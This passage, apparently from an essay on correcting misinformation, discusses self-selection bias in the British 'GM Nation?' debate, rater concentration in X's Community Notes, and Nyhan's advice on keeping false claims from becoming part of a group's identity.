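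*GM Nation?* shows how much the results of a public debate can depend on who chooses to take part. About 86% of the people who returned its questionnaires said they would not be happy to eat GM food. In a separate survey of the British public, only 36% opposed GM food, while 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. Relying on the people who turned up would have greatly exaggerated the opposition, or exaggerated the support if supporters had been keener to attend.

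X shows a published Community Note to everyone who sees the post, including people who would never have looked for a correction, so the readers are not self-selected. But volunteers write and rate the notes, and Andreou and Sirivianos found that a small minority of these volunteers cast most of the ratings.

Even if a correction persuades members of a closed group, what they hear afterwards may weaken its effect. Nyhan argues that the best approach is to stop false claims from becoming part of a group's identity, and to reduce the flow of messages from politicians and the media that reinforce those claims. That advice comes late for vaccines and GM crops, but it may be more useful for newer technologies, while supporters and opponents still disagree among themselves and haven't settled what a loyal member of their group must believe.
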